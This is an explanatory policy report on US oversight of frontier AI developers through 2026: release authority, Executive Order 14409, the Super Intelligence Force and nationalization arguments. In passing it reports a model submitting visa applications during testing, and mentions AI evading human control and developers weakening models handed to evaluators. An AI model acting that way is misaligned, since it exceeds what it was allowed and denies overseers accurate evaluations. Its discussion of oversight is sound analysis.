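# Can light-touch government oversight of frontier AI companies last as capabilities grow?

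## What is light-touch oversight, and what would it mean for it to last?

Under light-touch oversight, a government may advise and observe the companies that build the most capable AI systems and test those systems, but each company's board and executives make the final decisions on development and release. The United States, where most of these companies are, has broadly followed this pattern, though in 2026 federal officials began to intervene in individual releases. The most capable systems now matter to national security because they can find software flaws that armies, spies and criminals could exploit, so people disagree about whether light-touch oversight can last.

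Companies at this level are called frontier developers. The frontier is the highest capability that anyone has reached so far, so it moves with each new model, and a company can join the group or drop out of it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. It also counts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among American companies developing frontier models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among Chinese ones.

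Four of a frontier developer's decisions matter most: what to train, whether its own staff and systems may use a model before anyone outside does, whether and when to release the model and to whom (everyone, paying businesses, or a short list of partners), and how securely to store the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the company kept it from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and to organizations responsible for critical software. Anthropic made that choice itself. The power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is released is called release authority,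 and most of the argument about oversight concerns who holds it.

This report takes the term "light-touch" from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction by default, and they favor an international halt. The paper describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI: the halt, a US national project, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI work, and "Light-Touch", which they consider closest to the present. In the Light-Touch scenario, chief executives or boards run AI development instead of officials, and the US government does not intervene heavily in the companies' daily operations or governance. It may still require security measures against the theft of model weights, regulate to slow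 dangerous racing between companies, and buy AI for military and cyber uses.

That definition settles who is in charge but not how much regulation is too much. Barnett and Scher's options for reducing racing while keeping intervention light include inspections and audits, but also a limit on how many firms may operate and central allocation of computing capacity. A government that decides which firms may exist and how many chips each one gets has taken over decisions more consequential than most product launches. A usable boundary for light-touch oversight therefore has to be set separately for each decision.

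### A ladder of control

A government can gradually gain control of a company through many separate measures while leaving it in private hands. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) is named for this process and argues against the prediction of a new Manhattan Project, in which Washington would gather all frontier AI work into one state program. Cheng and Katzke reasoned that an outright takeover would mean absorbing an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding, whose leading laboratories are tightly integrated into companies such as Google, and that officials could meet their security aims more cheaply with other tools. They forecast soft nationalization but did not recommend it.

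Their thirteen sets of tools range from reporting duties, which many industries already have, to government-appointed directors. The term "soft nationalization" therefore describes a move toward more state control but doesn't mark a clear threshold. The ladder below sorts the measures by which decision moves to the state. On the lowest rung, companies police themselves. Six AI companies accepted voluntary terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

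1. Disclosure. Companies must publish or report how they manage risk and what has gone wrong. The state decides what a company may keep to itself, and nothing else. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.
2. Voluntary testing. Officials examine a model if the developer offers it. No decision moves, though officials gain warning of what is coming. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, called for a framework of this kind. Its text, in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber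 capability. The 30 days count back from release to outsiders, so a company may already be using the model internally.
3. Mandatory testing or supervision. The company can no longer refuse an examination, and officials may have standing access to its staff, records and systems. The state decides when outsiders look and how deeply. Cheng and Katzke point to the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. The company may still release a model that tested badly.
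4. Power to block a release. Officials can stop a launch, or order a company to withdraw a model already on sale. A license that companies must obtain in advance is the most formal version. The company still decides what to build and propose, but the state holds a veto over what goes out.
5. Power to direct work or computing capacity. The state tells the company what to build, or whom its chips must serve first. The choice of purpose moves.
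6. Ownership. The state holds the company or its assets and can appoint the people who run it, so every decision that belonged to the board is within its reach. Cheng and Katzke's precedents are the US government's majority stake in General Motors in 2009 and its full acquisition of the railroad Conrail in 1976.

The order is approximate at the top. A government that owns a tenth of a company's shares has less control than one that can block releases, and a special share called a "golden share" gives a government a veto over major decisions with almost no ownership.

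Oversight is no longer light-touch once officials can block a model's release. Suppose officials test a model and judge it dangerous, but the company's board judges it safe. Under disclosure, voluntary testing or supervision, the board can release the model anyway and accept the damage to its reputation. If officials had the power to block, they could stop the release.

Governments hold emergency powers over almost every industry, so the existence of those powers can't by itself mean that light-touch oversight has ended. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and its general-use version, Fable 5. The company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials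 eased the restrictions around the start of July, DW reported. For those weeks, the government held release authority over both models. A single episode like this is a breach of light-touch oversight, which ends when companies ordinarily plan their releases around official consent. Some in the industry would accept that change. In the same statement, Anthropic backed a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute makes the process transparent, fair and technically grounded.

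### Two hard cases

Some reviews are voluntary in law, but no company dares to refuse them. Section 3(c) of Trump's June order rules out reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and expected courts to stop any attempt. Yet about three weeks after the order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied by opening the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, but said such a process should not become the "long-term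 default".

Two weeks later OpenAI announced a public launch, after further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that examines frontier models. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing and reads the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), also describes a de facto licensing regime and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to pass.

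The evidence for a threat is circumstantial. Anthropic had not refused a review, and by its own account it had worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards. Other companies can infer from its treatment that cooperating would not protect them, but not what would happen if they refused. Outsiders also can't check what developers have agreed to, because the administration had still not published its framework in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

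Still, OpenAI launched in a way it did not prefer because officials asked it to. This kind of review should be classed with the power to block a release for as long as companies believe they cannot refuse. That belief is a weaker constraint than a statute, because if one company released a model over an official objection without consequences, the others would see that they could do the same.

A defense contractor may have private shareholders and an independent board but little say over what it makes, because one customer, the government, buys most of it. Barnett and Scher use the comparison to illustrate light-touch oversight, since contractors run themselves largely autonomously. The Cairo Review uses it to describe a much tighter arrangement, with private ownership, public dependence, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. Both descriptions fit,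 because the contractor decides how to build an aircraft, while the government decides whether to have one built and what it must do, and uses export licensing to control who else may buy it. The government therefore has the power to direct work, and it exercises much of that power by contract.

A frontier developer's independence therefore depends less on private ownership than on whether it can refuse the government and stay in business. Anthropic could in early 2026, when it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute hurt the company, but it also had a commercial business, with a model that it described in June as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A developer that depended mainly on classified work, or on chips and electricity that officials allocated, would be in a weaker position. Officials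 would make its important decisions, even if its directors kept their seats and no new law was passed.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Light-touch oversight could be stable in three senses. It could be durable, staying in place as models grow more capable. It could be resilient, surviving a sudden event such as a major cyberattack or a Chinese breakthrough, or returning afterwards. Or it could be safe, able to continue without catastrophe.

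An arrangement can have one of these properties without the others. Boards might keep control until a model causes a disaster, which would make the arrangement durable but unsafe. A government might also end a harmless arrangement by taking over a well-run company to gain an advantage over a rival. The June export controls tested resilience on a small scale. Officials overrode a company but eased the restrictions within about three weeks, and voluntary review remained the official policy. Durability could also decline without any shock if companies gradually come to depend on government contracts.

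Barnett and Scher write that they "have not seen a credible story" for how the light-touch situation is stable in the long run. Their claim mixes whether light-touch oversight will last with whether it is safe. One of their reasons is that they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. The rest are dangers: openly released models that help terrorists make biological weapons, defenses that cannot keep pace, AI systems that pursue their own goals, and war. Their fuller discussion also mixes the two questions. They call the current situation untenable because of a disrupted balance of power, misuse and misaligned systems, and then add that it is difficult to imagine governments staying out.

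The mixture is clearest where they consider how company-led development might end well. They sketch three endings: the United States could use a decisive military lead to impose control on AI elsewhere, defensive technology could make hostile AI harmless, or the United States and China could agree to monitor each other. Their main objections are that these endings risk war and depend on AI systems being fairly easy to align with human aims, and that some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. These objections are reasons to fear catastrophe, but they don't show that officials are likely to take decisions away from company boards.

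Danger could provoke a takeover, which would connect the two claims, but only if officials notice the danger in time, agree about it, and respond by making decisions themselves rather than asking for more information. Greater involvement alone would not amount to a takeover. A government could add disclosure duties, then compulsory tests, then resident supervisors, and still leave every release decision to the companies.

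## Who decides on a model's release in the United States, and how has that changed since 2023?

The company legally decides whether to release a model, as it did in 2023. No federal statute requires an American developer to get permission before a public release. Officials' practical influence has grown, even though companies now have fewer formal duties to the federal government than they had in 2024. An executive order in force that year required developers to share safety test results with the government, but it did not let officials delay a release. President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. By December 2026, his administration had reviewed top models from the three leading companies, persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily.

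### From promises to a duty to report

On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised that before releasing any model more powerful than those then on the market, they would have people inside and outside the firm test it for dangerous uses, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. In its announcement of the second round, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was coming.

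Under these terms, officials saw only what companies chose to show them. They had no right to examine a model and no say over its release. A company that declined to sign risked little beyond embarrassment. Signing carried a small legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer industry for national defense and demand information from it. Companies developing the most powerful models, or intending to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected those runs from intruders, who held the model weights, and what red-teaming had found. Until Commerce set its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.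 Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about a fifth of that. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters and their locations. Running at full speed, a cluster with that capacity would need 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to train a model at the reporting threshold for models. Officials could therefore learn where such a model might be trained before anyone had built it.

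This was the first time the federal government could compel frontier developers to disclose what they were doing. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who willfully refuses to supply required information can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine was too small to matter to these companies, but individuals could go to prison. The order required only disclosure, however. If a company had reported that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, officials would have had no power under the order to stop its release.

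Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finished it, so the revocation left no regulation in place.

The federal government began testing frontier models by agreement with their developers under the Biden administration, and the practice continued under Trump. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body set up under Biden, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Commerce Department added agreements with Google DeepMind,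 Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

CAISI's testers can find things that the 2023 reporting duty would never have revealed, because they test the model itself rather than rely on the company's account of it. But the arrangement lasts only as long as the developer cooperates. The agreements gave CAISI no veto, and a company could legally have declined to sign.

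### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21, 2026, but the administration withdrew that draft. He signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later. Much of it concerns defending computer networks. For example, the Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, sets out a three-part process for new models.

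Officials first choose a threshold on the classified cyber tests, and a model that scores above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cyber-defense agency before ruling on a model. A developer may ask for a ruling on a model it is still building. Because the tests are secret and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", a company that wants to know whether the framework applies to its model has to bring the model to the government first.

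The tests also measure only the danger of cyberattacks. A model with modest hacking skills that gave expert help with pathogens would not be covered. The 2023 order named biological, chemical and nuclear weapons alongside cyberattacks, as well as models that could evade human control.

Once a model qualifies, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days. Officials must accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone on the government side leaks or steals what the company has shared). The order doesn't define what counts as a failure or set any consequence for a bad result.

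The developer can then work with the government to choose which trusted partners get early access. This part of the order comes closest to transferring release authority, because officials help choose the first users. They have their own interest in that choice, because another section directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company may instead prefer to start with its largest customers.

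All of this is voluntary, but the disclaimer of licensing in section 3(c) only limits what officials can claim section 3 authorizes. It doesn't forbid them to use other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing authority. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic, which nothing in the order prohibited.

Section 5 also contains a standard clause that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or treated a voluntary review as compulsory, a developer could not sue them for breaking the order, only for violating some other law. Section 3's protections for companies therefore depend largely on the administration's willingness to respect them.

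### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. They finalized it in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner listed basic questions about the framework in the law and security journal *Lawfare*, including which models it covers, who may see the document, and whether a participating company may still share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release. If the American framework prohibited this sharing, the United States would be limiting what the British government could learn about a model that British citizens will use.

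Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. It differs in several ways from an ordinary license, such as the approval a new drug needs. A drug company submits an application, regulators judge it against published standards and issue a decision the company can challenge, and selling without approval is illegal. A frontier developer also submits its product for examination, but the standard is classified. Officials decide whether the model is covered, and the order provides for no decision on whether the company may release it. Releasing a model without a review is legal, although a company may expect trouble after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

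The framework therefore has less legal force than a license. It could still be harder on companies, because a company that is informally asked to wait has no published standard to cite and no ruling to appeal. Whether it is harder in practice depends on how officials act when they dislike a test result, which is hard to observe from outside.

Little public evidence suggests that the August framework has delayed a release. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department manages the reviews and that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had gone through them, but it mentioned no launch that officials had delayed. The clearest case of a government request changing a launch is still OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June and July, before the framework existed.

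A lack of reported delays is weak evidence, though. A company that knows about the 30-day window can schedule a later launch to allow for it, so the review can delay a release without the company missing its planned date. Companies also postpone models for their own commercial or safety reasons, and outsiders can't distinguish those delays from compliance with a government request unless the company or the government discloses the request.

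### The Accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The Accord applies to frontier models of the present kind, although "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. This is because Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the Accord's other title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

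Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. Microsoft, which had accepted government testing in May, is not among the six. As Mascellino sets them out, the terms call for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
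2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Unlike Executive Order 14409, the Accord covers training as well as release and isn't limited to hacking. But the auditor works for the company and reports to the board committee, which has no stated duty to pass anything on to officials. A company could therefore meet all four commitments without telling the government about an alarming discovery.

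The Accord also contains no penalties. Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it, and Trump called it "morally binding". He defended self-policing by saying that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily, though Commerce officials were already examining them. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people who misuse AI, but did not mention the FTC, which has the clearest power to act against a company that breaks a public promise.

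Some officials argue that the Accord has legal force through securities law. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and helps lead the administration's AI task force, told Curi that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately. Curi reports that Kupor and others think outside audits and direct reports to boards create liability serious enough to rival traditional regulation. They have a point, because a director who has read a damning audit can't later claim ignorance, and a company that hides the audit from investors may have committed fraud. But securities law protects investors from being misled, so a company that accurately disclosed a serious risk and released the model anyway could comply with it while endangering the public.

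The signatories and the White House also disagreed about whether the Accord was enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", that Zuckerberg used much the same words, and that the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The Accord leaves room for Congress to turn its measures into law later, but Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed it.

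### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force to follow up, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Kupor, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. Clayton's appointment puts an intelligence official in charge of a subject that the Commerce Department and the White House science office had largely handled.

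Its job is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine what the federal government should be responsible for, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The people doing that job disagree. Curi describes one camp, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, that has quietly encouraged some oversight. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow companies down or reduce competition. Kupor suggested that the work could end with different agencies regulating AI in their own fields, which would make a single licensing body less likely.

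The Force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this opened a 120-day window, which would end around February 12, 2027. The members also commissioned a study from the president's outside science advisers. It will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and what the Force calls "model control and accountability". The last two fall outside the cyber tests that determine which models the government reviews, so the study could support widening those tests. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

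The Force had already faced its first case. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The four leaders responded by warning every developer that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They assigned Michael, one of the skeptics of regulation, to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

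The Force's plan would restore some of the reporting the government lost in January 2025, but no new rule requires companies to take part. Executive Order 14110 legally required them to report on their models before anything had gone wrong. Under the plan they would report incidents, which is better for catching a model that has already misbehaved but worse for learning that a dangerous one is in training. A company that didn't report would be defying four officials with considerable powers in their other jobs, including the head of the agency that polices deceptive business practices and a senior official of a department that buys AI. That gives companies a reason to comply, but nobody has said what would happen if one didn't.

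On December 3 the Force met the six signatories again and set deadlines for the Accord's commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form the internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee. These accounts list SpaceX where the September reports listed xAI.

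Because the Accord sets dates, outsiders can check on New Year's Day whether each company has an auditor, but they will find it much harder to learn what the auditor is allowed to examine. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet every date and still release several models before an outside assessment is complete.

### December 2026 on the ladder of control

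The government's role varies by decision. Companies alone decide which models to train and when their own staff may start using them. Federal officials are entitled to less information about this than they were in 2024, since no federal order now requires a developer to report a training run or explain how it protects the model's weights. On these decisions, the federal government relies on companies to police themselves and volunteer information, although some states require disclosure.

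At least for models with strong cyber capabilities, the official arrangement for release is voluntary testing, the second rung, with officials also helping to choose the first outside users. In practice, it has at times worked like the fourth rung, the power to block a release, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Only the order to Anthropic was legally binding, and it was issued under export law. The government has almost entirely skipped the third rung. It has no general right to examine a model and no inspectors with standing access to a company's records, so it can press a company about a release without the regular information a bank supervisor would have.

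This arrangement could easily change. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months before a new president revoked it, which took only his signature. Executive Order 14409 could be revoked the same way, the Accord is not legally binding, and the Force has only until February to propose something else. The administration could stop asking for reviews, or ask for much more, without a vote in Congress. It would need one only if it wanted the power to refuse a release outright.

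## Why might growing capabilities end company control, and where can that argument fail?

Whether officials will ask for more depends partly on how capable the models become. The argument that growing capabilities will end company control has four premises:

1. Frontier models become important to national security.
2. States do not leave assets of that importance to private decision.
3. Milder measures, such as disclosure rules and testing, will not satisfy them.
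4. They are able to take control.

If all four are true, company boards will eventually lose the final say over what their companies build and release. The argument is about whether company control can last, not whether it is safe, so good behavior by the companies would not refute it.

### Models as security assets

The limited release of Mythos is the clearest public evidence that frontier models already matter to national security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a preview version found thousands of serious software flaws within a few weeks, nearly all without human steering. Every major operating system and web browser had some. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times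 without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable. But the maintainers of all three programs patched the flaws, and Anthropic gave up wider sales by limiting the preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organizations. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

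Attackers were using AI too. In September, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a workshop for hacking tools run by Chinese undergraduates. In *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Otto (2026) concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had.

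The behavior of the National Security Agency (NSA) is better evidence than any company's description of its own product, because the agency used Anthropic's Mythos model despite a strong bureaucratic reason to avoid the supplier. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American government ones. In April, Axios reported that it was using Mythos even though the Defense Department, which oversees it, had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to cut the company off. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. The NSA could use it to break into networks in China or Iran, though it isn't clear whether the engineers took part in active operations. In June, a US official said that Mythos had found flaws in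 classified government systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

In November 2026, AI also produced results in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. An internal Anthropic model found a new quantum algorithm for some problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on such problems being hard to solve. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards, but expected it to improve. Three of Anthropic's four papers supported the security of some lattice systems. The immediate damage was therefore small, but a mathematical attack fits in a short paper, so it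 could spread even if the model that found it never left the company.

Capabilities are also growing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year if the pace holds. The tasks are mostly software work, so the results are weak evidence of progress in logistics or battlefield planning. They are more relevant to hacking, which is largely software work.

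A skeptic could answer that any one capability soon stops being strategic, because defenders patch the flaws, competitors catch up and access widens. A state would then gain little from monopolizing it, since many people could buy it. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to qualifying security professionals through three tiers of access, six months after judging the preview too dangerous for general release.

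But each new model can open another gap between those who have it and those who don't, so a government has more reason to want early access to future models than permanent custody of one. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the NSA was seeking such early access while taking a key role in the voluntary testing program.

Officials also act on how important they think a technology is. The Cairo Review points out that when heads of AI companies compare their products to nuclear weapons, they strengthen the case for exceptional state authority over them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the comparison because his chips also run video games and medical imaging. Even if he is right, governments could still take control from companies if enough officials believe the comparison.

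### Why states might not leave them to companies

The best-known case for expecting a government takeover is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do people's intellectual work. He thought it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

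Aschenbrenner gave several reasons why growing capabilities might end company control. He expected superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and democracies do not let company executives command such weapons. He doubted that any private company could protect its model weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He also thought that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project could use some of its lead to work on safety.

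He expected the change to be abrupt, as in March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending more than a tenth of its national income. He thought the shock in AI might come from a model that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems by itself, or from the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the leading companies. He could imagine the government then having a relationship with AI companies like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without formal nationalization, with the companies merging their efforts more or less voluntarily.

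Aschenbrenner expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has just begun. His technical forecast has done well so far, since a model that can find and exploit serious flaws by itself arrived in April 2026. But the government responded with voluntary reviews, a temporary export restriction, a pledge and a task force, and the leading companies have not merged. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, noting that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

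The Cairo Review predicts slower escalation and names four events that could speed it up. One is a model crossing a widely recognized danger threshold, especially if its own developer says that general release would be unsafe. Mythos was an early case. Another is officials learning too late about a major training run or deployment, which could happen at any time because no federal rule requires companies to report training runs.

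Military dependence could have the same effect. A government that relies on a model for cyber operations, targeting or attack warning will demand assured access and the right to override the supplier. The NSA's use of Mythos is a step in that direction, though the agency may find the model useful without depending on it. The last possible trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival had integrated frontier models into its armed forces in a way that threatened the American lead. As of early December 2026, no public event clearly fits that description.

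Some of these pressures were already present in 2026, yet companies still decided what to train and, in most cases, what to release. The Cairo Review expects the government to begin with reporting and evaluations, then attach conditions to deployment, and later bring companies into classified work and direct some of their capacity. It expects officials to seriously consider outright seizure only if those stages disappoint them or a crisis occurs. This sequence is close to the soft nationalization that Cheng and Katzke forecast.

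Many technologies essential to armed forces have stayed in private hands. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner on the forum LessWrong, accepts his assumptions about rapid progress and military importance but argues that, by the same reasoning, people would have expected a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private firms produce and use most of it. Steel, explosives and computing followed a similar course. Governments protect their advantage by guarding the last few steps of production. Someone who understands jet engines still can't build a stealth bomber without its blueprints and engineers.

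The comparison depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a military capability. If agencies must combine the model with secret data and specialized tools, they can guard those and buy the model like any other customer. If the model is nearly a weapon as delivered, they will want to guard the model itself. The evidence from Mythos is mixed. It found software flaws and developed ways to exploit them almost unaided, which suggests it is close to a finished weapon. But the NSA reportedly needed Anthropic's engineers on site to adapt it, which makes it look more like an industrial input.

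Another difference, according to a commenter on the essay, is that electricity has no single hard step that a government can deny to its rivals, while training a frontier model requires an enormous cluster of advanced chips. A thief who copies the finished weights gets the model without building the cluster, so the weights are worth guarding in a way that knowledge of power stations never was.

That is a good argument for state involvement in security, but a weaker one for state control of the companies. Officials could vet employees, inspect data centers and set rules for storing weights while the company still chose its products. With earlier technologies, governments sometimes stopped at that kind of involvement and sometimes went further.

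### Whether milder measures would be enough

Testing is enough for officials who only want warning of what a model can do, but not for those who want to keep a capability out of other hands, because testing doesn't limit who may use the model. Barnett and Scher leave open which dangerous capabilities the US government would want to control alone. The government would not want even a careful and cooperative company to have any such capability.

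Tests also rely on the developer's honesty. Barnett and Scher say a company could undermine a government evaluation by handing over a weaker version of the model, making little effort to draw out dangerous abilities, skipping the relevant tests or withholding the results. Officials who suspected any of this would have reason to demand standing access to the company's staff and records.

Aschenbrenner sees slowness as the main weakness of regulation. He thinks rules might work if AI developed slowly, but he expects a period in which the situation changes every week. He imagines officials who have ambiguous signs that the next model may be unsafe, just as they learn that China has stolen the current one. They must decide whether to delay a training run for three months, and published standards and a consultation period would not help them much.

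Release reviews also miss anything a model discovers while it is still inside the company. In early December 2026, news reports said the NSA had asked AI developers to stop looking for weaknesses in widely used encryption, at least temporarily. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the effort to a secret regulatory regime. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency pushed back. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had made the request.

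If the reports are right, officials tried to influence what companies may investigate with their own models, and no release review covers such research. This supports the premise that testing would not satisfy officials. But the reports describe a request, which officials could make without taking over a company.

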